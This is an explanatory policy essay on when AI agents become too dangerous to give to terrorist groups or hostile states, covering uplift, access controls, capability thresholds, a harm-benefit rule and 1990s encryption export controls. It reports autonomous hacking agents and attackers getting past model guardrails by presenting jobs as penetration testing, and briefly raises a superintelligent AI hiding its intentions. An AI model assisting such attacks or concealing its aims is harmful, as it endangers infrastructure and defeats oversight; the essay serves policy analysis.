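# When AI systems become too dangerous to give to terrorist groups or hostile states: access restrictions and capability thresholds

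## Who is excluded, from what, and at what level

Governments and AI developers restrict who may use some AI systems and for what purposes. Ordinary information tools carry few such restrictions, and hardly anyone proposes to stop terrorist groups from using search engines. But most people would object to a terrorist group commanding several thousand AI agents, each about as good as a trained professional. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or other programs, to carry out tasks with many steps instead of only answering questions. If both reactions are right, access should depend on who the user is above some level of capability between these two examples. People disagree about where that level lies, who should set it and whether anyone can enforce it.

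### Information and skilled work

Software updates show the difference between the two tools. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, it publishes the corrected version, and anyone can compare the new code with the old. The changed lines tend to point to the flaw, which remains open on every machine that has not been updated. The information an attacker needs is therefore already public and a search engine will find it, but using it takes skill. Comparing the versions is slow and laborious, as the Hindustan Times explained in *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The attacker must then write a working attack, find machines that lack the update and break in.

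Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes an AI system that researchers found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, used several language models and ran round the clock. It compared versions of popular website software, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not updated, without a person approving the steps. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst on the team, called it the first case they had identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding the flaw to breaking in.

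The operator of that server obtained labour rather than secret information. Someone using a hacking manual must understand it, notice when a step fails and work out why, whereas someone using an AI agent can state a goal and leave that work to the agent. The FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and turns plain-language goals into commands. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.) The FBI reports that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions have gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

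AI agents also let a group expand its hacking without recruiting people. A group that wants ten human hackers has to find them, pay them and trust each of them not to talk to the police. Chan's Brookings Institution essay, *AI risks from non-state actors*, describes hundreds or thousands of agents searching for security holes in parallel and writing new code as they go.

The line between supplying information and doing work is blurry. A chatbot that corrects a user's mistakes does part of a tutor's job, and an agent that exists only as software cannot mix chemicals. So far, agents have also helped attackers do more of what they already did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the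 agency's 2026 review. That is roughly what one would expect if agents mainly supply labour. It is limited comfort, since old weaknesses are plentiful and many attackers probably lacked the labour to exploit them.

### Three kinds of untrusted group

An untrusted group is a group that the party controlling access expects to misuse a system. The judgement is always somebody's: a company that Washington distrusts may be a valued customer in Beijing. Untrusted groups also differ enormously in what they can do already. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use a scale of five levels of attacker that their employer, the American research organisation RAND, had published two years earlier. Each level describes roughly the most that a single cyber operation might draw on. Condensed to three kinds of group, the scale looks like this:

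| Group | People and time for one operation | Budget for it | What it has without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small cells | One person, several days to several weeks | Up to $1,000–$10,000 | At most some personal attack infrastructure |
| Organised terrorist or criminal groups | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| Hostile states | 100 to 1,000 specialists, one year to several years | Up to $10 million–$1 billion | Legal cover, interception of communications, at the top decades of groundwork |

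The middle row includes only well-resourced terrorist organisations, and poorer ones belong in the row above. Each budget covers one operation, and a leading state can run more than a hundred $10 million operations a year. RAND (2024) cites allegations that North Korea, a poor country, spends around $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

Part of the gap is in the methods each kind of attacker can use. RAND's experts considered 38 ways to steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and judged eight of them probably infeasible for anyone less capable than a state. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These judgments cover only cyber operations, so they can't be used to infer who could grow a pathogen or build a bomb.

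Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with a system than with the other tools available to them. Qi Haotian, in a reply to Chan, measures it against an actor's baseline skills, so the same system gives different users different uplift. Suppose, generously, that one agent equals one experienced professional. A thousand agents would take a terrorist organisation from the ten people in the table to about the headcount of the largest state operation, roughly a hundredfold increase, while a state that already has a thousand specialists would only double its headcount. The terrorist organisation would gain far more relative to its starting point, but it would still not equal a state because it would lack the legal cover, the intercepted communications and the decades of groundwork.

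The group that gains the most capability from AI may not be the most dangerous. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that states keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations, while AI lowers the barriers for everyday criminals. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that state-sponsored attackers will remain the greatest threat, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

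Attackers with very different resources have already used ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports several cases, none involving a terrorist organisation. In one, a Chinese-speaking attacker exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean banks. In another, a South Korean gang took about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, and police have arrested seven suspects. In a third, a Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. These figures do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what each attacker would have managed without the tool.

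### How a system reaches its users

Nobody can take back information that a person has read, but whoever controls the computer an agent runs on can stop the agent. The power to refuse or withdraw access therefore depends on where the model's weights are.

With a hosted service, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a customer, watch what customers ask for and close an account halfway through a task. It can also add safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and account checks) to stop harmful use. One safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it rates as dangerous.

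When a developer bans a group, it can block only the accounts it knows about, and the group may return through someone else's account. Google's researchers have described underground services that resell unauthorised access to powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. In October and early November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents searching for the keys to commercial AI accounts, and the attackers used stolen keys to continue the search, IBTimes UK reported in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks*.

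Trusted access gives vetted customers capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. The provider refuses anyone who has not passed a know-your-customer check, in which it verifies the customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The provider can withdraw access, as with any hosted account, but an employee of a vetted customer may still share a login.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. People run these models on their own or rented machines, which limits the monitoring of misuse, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has pointed out. ARTEX, though a program rather than a model, shows how recall fails once copies exist. Its author removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but in early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 installations exposed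 to the internet.

Good security can prevent the theft of a model's weights, but the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

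A group can also try to train its own model on rented computing power. The cloud company can turn the customer away or cut it off before training ends, but after that the customer has the weights and can move them elsewhere. The main obstacle is cost. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A state's top-priority operation in the table above could afford that, but the groups in the middle row could not come close. Matching an older model's performance quickly gets cheaper, however. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

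### Restrictions and thresholds

An actor-based restriction grants or denies access according to who the user is. For example, a developer might refuse every customer in North Korea. A use-based restriction blocks certain requests no matter who makes them, as when a classifier stops all requests for code to attack a power station.

Use-based restrictions treat everyone alike, which is both their appeal and their drawback. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model that will not discuss virology, which may hinder a bioterrorist but also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. In cyber work, legitimate and malicious requests can be worded identically, because an intruder can pose as a penetration tester hired by a company to break into its own network. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, partly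 because they were cheap and partly because they had no observable guardrails when the user presented the job as penetration testing.

Asking who the user is would separate a tester from an intruder, but often nobody knows the user's identity. On 26 November 2026, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said that attackers using AI agents had broken into Swiss organisations in four of five confirmed attacks. Two of the victims operated critical infrastructure, though neither suffered major disruption. The attackers remain unidentified, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

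Export controls are an older way for governments to restrict access based on who is seeking it. These laws require a government licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. They can also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export and calls a "deemed export". An American firm that shows a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in its Texas office may therefore need a licence.

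A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government promises or requires extra restrictions. The safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 use such thresholds, matching the precautions the company must take to what a model can do. For instance, a developer might promise to give only vetted users access to a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The US government has its own category, the covered frontier model, for models it designates under a June 2026 order because of their advanced cyber capabilities.

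Ability is hard to measure, so rule-makers often settle for a proxy threshold, a limit on something easier to measure, such as the length of an encryption key, the amount of computing used to train a model, or the performance of a chip. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. An exporter can calculate TPP from the chip's specifications without knowing anything about the models a customer will train.

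Fixed thresholds on capability and on training compute go out of date in opposite directions. As training gets cheaper, a fixed capability threshold applies to ever smaller developers, someday perhaps private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. They think a threshold relative to other models may remain more feasible, although it would stop restricting each dangerous ability once that ability became common. A fixed limit on training compute becomes too loose, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate holds, in two years a developer will be able to match a model that sits exactly at the limit today with an eighth of the compute, well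 below the limit.

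## The argument from distrust, and where it needs a threshold

The case for restricting a capable AI agent starts from a refusal that few people would dispute. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. We would not hand group G an agent able to do X.
2. Releasing the agent without restriction hands it to G.
3. So nobody should release the agent without restriction.

G might be a terrorist organisation, and X might be the ability to shut down a power grid. An unrestricted release can mean publishing the model's weights or offering a hosted service to anyone with a payment card.

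The conclusion follows only if the harm G would do with the agent outweighs what everyone else would lose through the restriction. Most people would also refuse to give a terrorist organisation a lorry, a mobile phone or a chemistry textbook, yet shops sell all of these to anyone. Unlike a gift to G, an open sale also benefits everyone else. The harm outweighs the loss for some values of X but not for others, so the argument needs a threshold.

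### Early versions

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders planned to make what it developed freely available. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs held by many people would probably contain bad actors in the same way. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta later made a similar balance-of-power argument for open models.

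The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reprinted the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and thought that both sides feared the wrong people. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work along the way, Dr. Amoral downloads it and skips the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone. Alexander also doubted that many AIs would have time to balance one another if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond the human level within weeks. He distrusted careless people, whom no list of terrorists or sanctioned states would identify.

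At least one founder, Ilya Sutskever, took this argument seriously. In a message that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that if a safe AI system was harder to build than an unsafe one and progress was sudden, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer.

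In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the problem of carelessness from that of misuse. He calls the first the control problem (getting an AI to do what its designers intend) and the second the political problem (getting those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good). Openness makes the control problem harder because it narrows the gap between competitors. If safety work takes six months after the rest of a system is finished, a developer with a shorter lead cannot do that work without losing the lead. Openness has conflicting effects on the political problem. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, but it also increases the number of independent actors who could do damage. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. Its release becomes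 more likely as more people gain the ability to make it.

Two years later, Bostrom developed that point with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, supposing that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but some people would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to it, the chance of finding such a person among a hundred vetted holders of a weapon is about one in ten thousand, whereas a hundred million holders would include about a hundred of them. Premise 2 is strongest here, because a release to everyone reaches the residual without anyone choosing it as a customer. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018),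 is less convinced that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and also warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

The fullest policy version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It considers "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, too unpredictable to deter, so it proposes limiting what they can get by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI services. It calls this nonproliferation, after the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

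Their test for when to restrict a technology has two stages. If it helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it favours attackers, the decision depends on whether the harm stays local or can grow to a catastrophe. They regard restriction as debatable for local harm and necessary for catastrophic harm, which would explain why lorries stay on sale even though they can be used in attacks. They class AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure as capable of catastrophic harm.

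### What the refusal takes for granted

People who refuse to give G an agent usually imagine it doing what G wants. Alexander thought this was optimistic for very powerful AI. He wrote that if Dr. Evil really could use a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he did not expect anyone to have that much control over the first one. If an agent does not obey its holder, checking the holder's intentions gives little protection. An unreliable agent is less useful to G, which weakens the case for excluding G in particular, but it may be dangerous in anyone's hands, including a vetted customer's. The argument from distrust therefore fits best for a middle range of agents, which are capable enough to do serious harm and obedient enough that whether they do depends on their holder's aims.

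The refusal also matters only if G cannot get something similar elsewhere, such as another company's model, a published model, or a hired hacker. Alexander has changed his mind about open models partly for a related reason. In 2015 he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading laboratory. His 2026 *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a world where progress depends on computing power, so the holder of a published model can use it but cannot improve on it much. He puts the best published models about six months behind the best closed ones and is now neutral on whether to ban them. With that gap, a closed developer that refuses G keeps a given ability from it for about six months, after which G can download the equivalent.

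The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that limits on releases burden companies and ordinary users instead of the attackers who do the harm. They want stronger justification for a measure when it acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of restriction. An identity check before a customer uses a hacking agent might delay a legitimate tester by an afternoon, whereas a ban on publishing models would affect every researcher who works with them.

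Finally, whoever keeps G out must deserve the power to do so. In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016) reported that people in the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and that many were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build general AI in a few hands. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander's essay. He wanted the public to demand transparency and oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. Someone who fears such projects more than they fear Dr. Evil can accept both premises and still prefer open release.

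### Whose enemies

Premise 1 uses the word "we", but each state has its own list of groups it would refuse. An American official may refuse an agent to a Chinese military institute and give it to the Pentagon, and a Chinese official may do the reverse by the same reasoning. An open release gives the agent to somebody on every state's list, so each state has a reason to object to another's open releases. Even if an American company restricts a model to US allies, the model has still reached groups that China distrusts.

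The lists do overlap. Hendrycks and his co-authors leave rival great powers out of their nonproliferation scheme because they want those powers to take part in it. They point out that self-preservation once led Washington to work with Moscow and Beijing to control weapons of mass destruction, and they think China could come to guard its AI chips for the same reason. It seems plausible that rival states would agree about a group that openly seeks mass casualties. They are much less likely to agree about a state's hackers, because that state regards them as its defenders.

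Allies and colleagues disagree as well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner criticised reported plans for the United Arab Emirates to receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, objecting that the country is autocratic, bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. An official who worries mainly about strategic rivalry with China, rather than repression, might put the same country on the trusted list to keep it from aligning with China.

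People differ over which groups they distrust, but some distrust is better justified than others. Whether a group has attempted mass murder is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who is asking. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would likely have chosen to use them. But the argument from distrust doesn't include such facts, so anyone can use a political opponent as the group G.

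The premises don't limit G to foreigners or criminals either. If X is the ability to watch every citizen or to run an army without needing soldiers' consent, many people would refuse it to their own government. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep such systems from malicious actors and also to stop any individual, company or government from abusing them, "up to and including a self-coup" (an elected leader's seizure of unlawful power). He warns that dealing with one of these dangers while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake.

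The argument is awkward when applied to a company, because the developer has the agent first and each restriction on outsiders gives the developer, or the developer and its government, a larger advantage over them. Alexander was relaxed about this in 2015 because he expected governments to break up a company that grew too strong, and thought that even a world run by Google would be a far smaller disaster than human extinction. That comparison is less helpful for a hacking agent, because the danger of sharing one is a serious attack that falls well short of extinction.

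Governments are also hard to exclude, since a state can usually compel a company on its own territory to cooperate, and they have legitimate uses for capable agents, such as defending hospitals and power grids. A flat refusal would often fail or do more harm than good. For governments, the argument supports limits on use. Bengio proposes new checks and balances, treaties, and a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries under multilateral governance. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about a government's power over developers, and cite the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a troubling example of state control.

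### A rule for deciding

The missing comparison between harm and benefit can be written as a rule. Restrict access when

a × (p1 − p0) × H × (1 − e) > B

Here a is the number of attacks that untrusted groups would attempt in a given period. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p1 with the system and p0 with the best substitute, so p1 − p0 is uplift expressed as a probability. H is the harm from one successful attack, and e is the share of excluded groups that gain access anyway, for instance through stolen accounts. B is the benefit that legitimate users lose because of the restriction in the same period, in the same units as H.

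The figures in this example are invented. Untrusted groups make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success with the system and a 0.1% chance without it, a success kills 10,000 people, and half of the excluded groups get access anyway. The restriction then averts 20 × 0.004 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 400 expected deaths a year. If a rival publishes a model that raises the chance of success without the system to 0.4%, the same restriction averts only 100. The table changes one input at a time from the starting case.

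| Invented case | What changes | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | – | 400 |
| Better substitute | p0 rises from 0.1% to 0.4% | 100 |
| Leakier restriction | e rises from 50% to 90% | 80 |
| Smaller attacks | H falls from 10,000 to 100 | 4 |

Suppose that the restriction also delays medical research, doing harm equivalent to 250 deaths a year. The developer should restrict the model in the starting case and release it once the better substitute appears, even though the model has not changed. The right threshold therefore depends on circumstances outside the model, and a developer that sets it once, in terms of test scores, will eventually have the wrong threshold.

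It can move the other way too. Toner mentions that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would raise p1 for a model that everyone had judged safe to release. A terrorist movement that turns from bombings to pathogens would raise both a and H.

The rule also explains the original contrast between agents and search engines. A search engine may help somebody plan an attack, but other engines and libraries keep p0 close to p1, and the public would lose a great deal if access depended on vetting. A hacking agent that does a professional's work could provide a large uplift, and far fewer people might legitimately need it.

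Harm can matter more than ease of use. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. He doubts that the first, a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, would devastate civilisation, since most cities would probably escape. The second is a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, and he expects it to devastate civilisation within a few years. The weapons are equally difficult to build and differ only in the harm they could do. The threshold for help with pathogens should therefore be set at a much lower level of ability than the threshold for help with ordinary fraud.

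The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a group that knows it has a capable agent may try more often. If access raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30 in the starting case, the restriction would avert 650 expected deaths instead of 400. The groups that get in anyway are also unlikely to be average, because a state's hackers can steal an account more easily than a lone extremist can. If the half that got in accounted for four-fifths of the danger, the restriction would avert only 160 expected deaths.

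The probabilities are the hardest part of the rule to estimate. With 20 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success means one success every fifty years on average, so nobody could distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% using the record of past attacks. Developers can run uplift trials on parts of the task, but experts still have to guess the chance that a whole attack succeeds. The rule is therefore probably more reliable for identifying what a decision depends on than for making the decision.

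Alexander would sometimes wait for better evidence. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments will clamp down. He thinks the same may hold even for bioterrorism, because the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small first attack would then serve as the warning. He would spend political effort on advance restrictions only where the first warning would come too late, as he believes it would with a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions.

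Waiting is a bad idea in the invented starting case. With 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the first successful attack comes after ten years on average and kills 10,000 people. Alexander acknowledges a version of this problem, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack while the uplift is still small. Waiting makes more sense for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most do limited damage.

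### Nonproliferation or adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner shares most of the concerns of advocates of restriction. She agrees that AI is advancing in fields such as coding and research, that it could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she denies that strict nonproliferation is therefore the only answer.

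Her objection depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so only a few companies can do it and a government can watch them. But matching an older model keeps getting cheaper, as happened with GPT-3, and she says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of capability, so the number of people who can obtain a model that can do it keeps growing.

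She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

She proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. Governments and companies could help infrastructure operators change their security practices, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She supports trials that forecast which capabilities are coming and delays in releasing dangerous ones to lengthen the buffer, but she opposes a plan to prevent their spread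 indefinitely.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the stage of an attack they address. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds. In the rule's terms, avoidance lowers a, defence lowers both p1 and p0, and remedy lowers H. For an attack on infrastructure, their examples include better intrusion detection, information-sharing networks and plans for rapid repair.

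These measures work even against attackers whom no restriction stops. In the invented starting case, an unrestricted release leads to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The restriction reduces them only to 600, because half the groups get access anyway and the rest use the substitute. Halving the harm of each attack would reduce them to 500 without the restriction and 300 with it. When the better substitute arrives, the restriction alone leaves 900 expected deaths, while halving the harm alone still leaves 500. These figures assume that someone knows how to halve the harm and can pay for it.

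Kapoor and Narayanan argue from the history of computer security that defenders can manage. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks it, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. For biological attacks, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends controls on later steps, such as getting materials and specialised equipment, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk again.

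*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared before Toner's essay, but it answers much of this in arguing against relying on defence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish software that its maker updates constantly, such as the Chrome browser, from the systems that run water and power. Operators of those systems may leave known flaws open for years or decades because the equipment cannot be shut down, its supplier has gone out of business, or other machinery depends on the old version. Using AI to find flaws does not help defenders much if nobody can install the fixes. In biology, they argue, a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. They add that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on a shield against nuclear missiles but failed to build an impermeable one.

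This is a good reply to the fuzzer example, which comes mostly from software that people can patch, but a weaker reply to Toner's point about cost. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that computing power is the main driver of AI performance, with a correlation above 95%, and conclude that limits on chips will hold rogue actors back. But even if computing power separates strong models from weak ones in any given year, the amount needed for a given ability can keep falling. If defence is slow and restriction short-lived, each side may be right that the other's remedy is weak. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail too, and says she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

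The policies differ less than the slogans suggest. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to restriction. Toner accepts delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. They disagree with Hendrycks and his co-authors about how long to keep controls going once cheap equivalents exist, and how much surveillance to accept in order to do so. Toner speaks of a delay of months or years, while Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is a few months at most.

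Even a short delay can help if people use it to adapt, but Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they may not. Adaptation requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of operators to act and spend money, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by order. In the invented starting case, a restriction that lasts six months before an equal substitute appears averts 200 expected deaths. After that, expected deaths are 1,000 a year if hospitals and utilities have changed nothing, or 500 a year if they have used the six months to halve the harm of an attack.

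## Earlier export thresholds: encryption keys and fast computers

In the 1990s, the United States used numerical thresholds to limit exports of encryption and fast computers, two dual-use technologies (ones with both civil and military uses). The encryption threshold was based on key length, and the computer threshold on operations per second. Both were proxy thresholds, and officials raised them repeatedly as technology spread. By 2000 they had largely abandoned the limit on key length.

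### What the length of a key measures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper who knows no weakness in the cipher has to try keys until one works, which on average takes half the possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as finding a 40-bit key.

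In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, publicly broke a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted in the 1970s and banks used widely. The group's machine cost less than $250,000, tried about 90 billion keys per second and found the key in 56 hours. The table shows how long the same machine would take to try every key of a given length.

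| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.5 years |
| 75 bits | 38 billion trillion | 13,000 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 million billion trillion | 440 million years |

Key length was a good measure of the work needed to read a message by trying every key, but it left out the price of that work, which kept falling. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had already hired seven cryptographers to estimate what length was safe. They recommended at least 75 bits for data in use at the time and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, according to the IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The 15 extra bits allow for computing power doubling every 16 months. At that rate, breaking a 40-bit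 key becomes about 180 times cheaper in ten years.

A longer key puts almost no extra burden on its user, so a foreign software maker could easily offer one. American firms that stayed within a fixed limit on key length had to sell products abroad that became steadily easier for both criminals and intelligence agencies to break.

### From 40 bits to 56

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. On 17 July 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush agreed with the Software Publishers Association to loosen the controls, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. The association thought annual sales of encryption software could top $5 billion within five years. The agreement eased licensing for two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of 40 bits or less, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography,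 Second Edition*. The State Department still refused to license the DES cipher for most customers, except some banks and foreign subsidiaries of American firms. In practice 40 bits became the general dividing line. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that products with 40-bit keys generally moved to the Commerce Department's control, whatever cipher they used.

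In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved the rest of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's control. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), from the department's Bureau of Export Administration, let firms export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products. These would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The bureau would renew the permission every six months if the firm kept to its plan. Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained excluded. The two years were due to end on 31 December 1998, about five months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke its 56-bit key.

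### Source code in court

Because software is also text, the controls were challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, Snuffle, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the source code (the version of a program that people read and write), a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. It later dropped the requirement for the paper.

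In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the licensing of source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can directly control a computer. The majority answered that a text does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. The majority did not rule on object code, the version that a computer runs.

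The judges objected most to the officials' discretion. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and no court could review their decision. Bernstein had exchanged many letters with the government without learning how the rules applied to his program. A company with a 40-bit product, by contrast, could check the key length and expect a review of perhaps a week. This predictability is the main advantage of a published number, and the reason some critics now want an equivalent of key length for AI.

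Snuffle also exposed a gap in the export rules, which restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that cannot be reversed, and programmers use them for tasks such as checking for errors. Bernstein showed that a hash function could form the core of an encryption system, using source code that filled fewer than four printed pages. The 1996 rules let anyone export that code in a printed book but required a licence to export it on a disk.

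The ruling stopped being a precedent when the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the regulations before the rehearing. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

### The rules of 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's new regulations, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January. Firms could now export encryption of any key length to non-government customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments needed a licence. In October, a second *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

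The actor-based restrictions, on seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, outlasted the numerical one but had little effect on published source code. A programmer could post free encryption code on the internet after telling the bureau where to find it. Under the January rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a barred country, and nobody had to screen the downloads, so users in Iran could download it too.

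### Computer speed and country tiers

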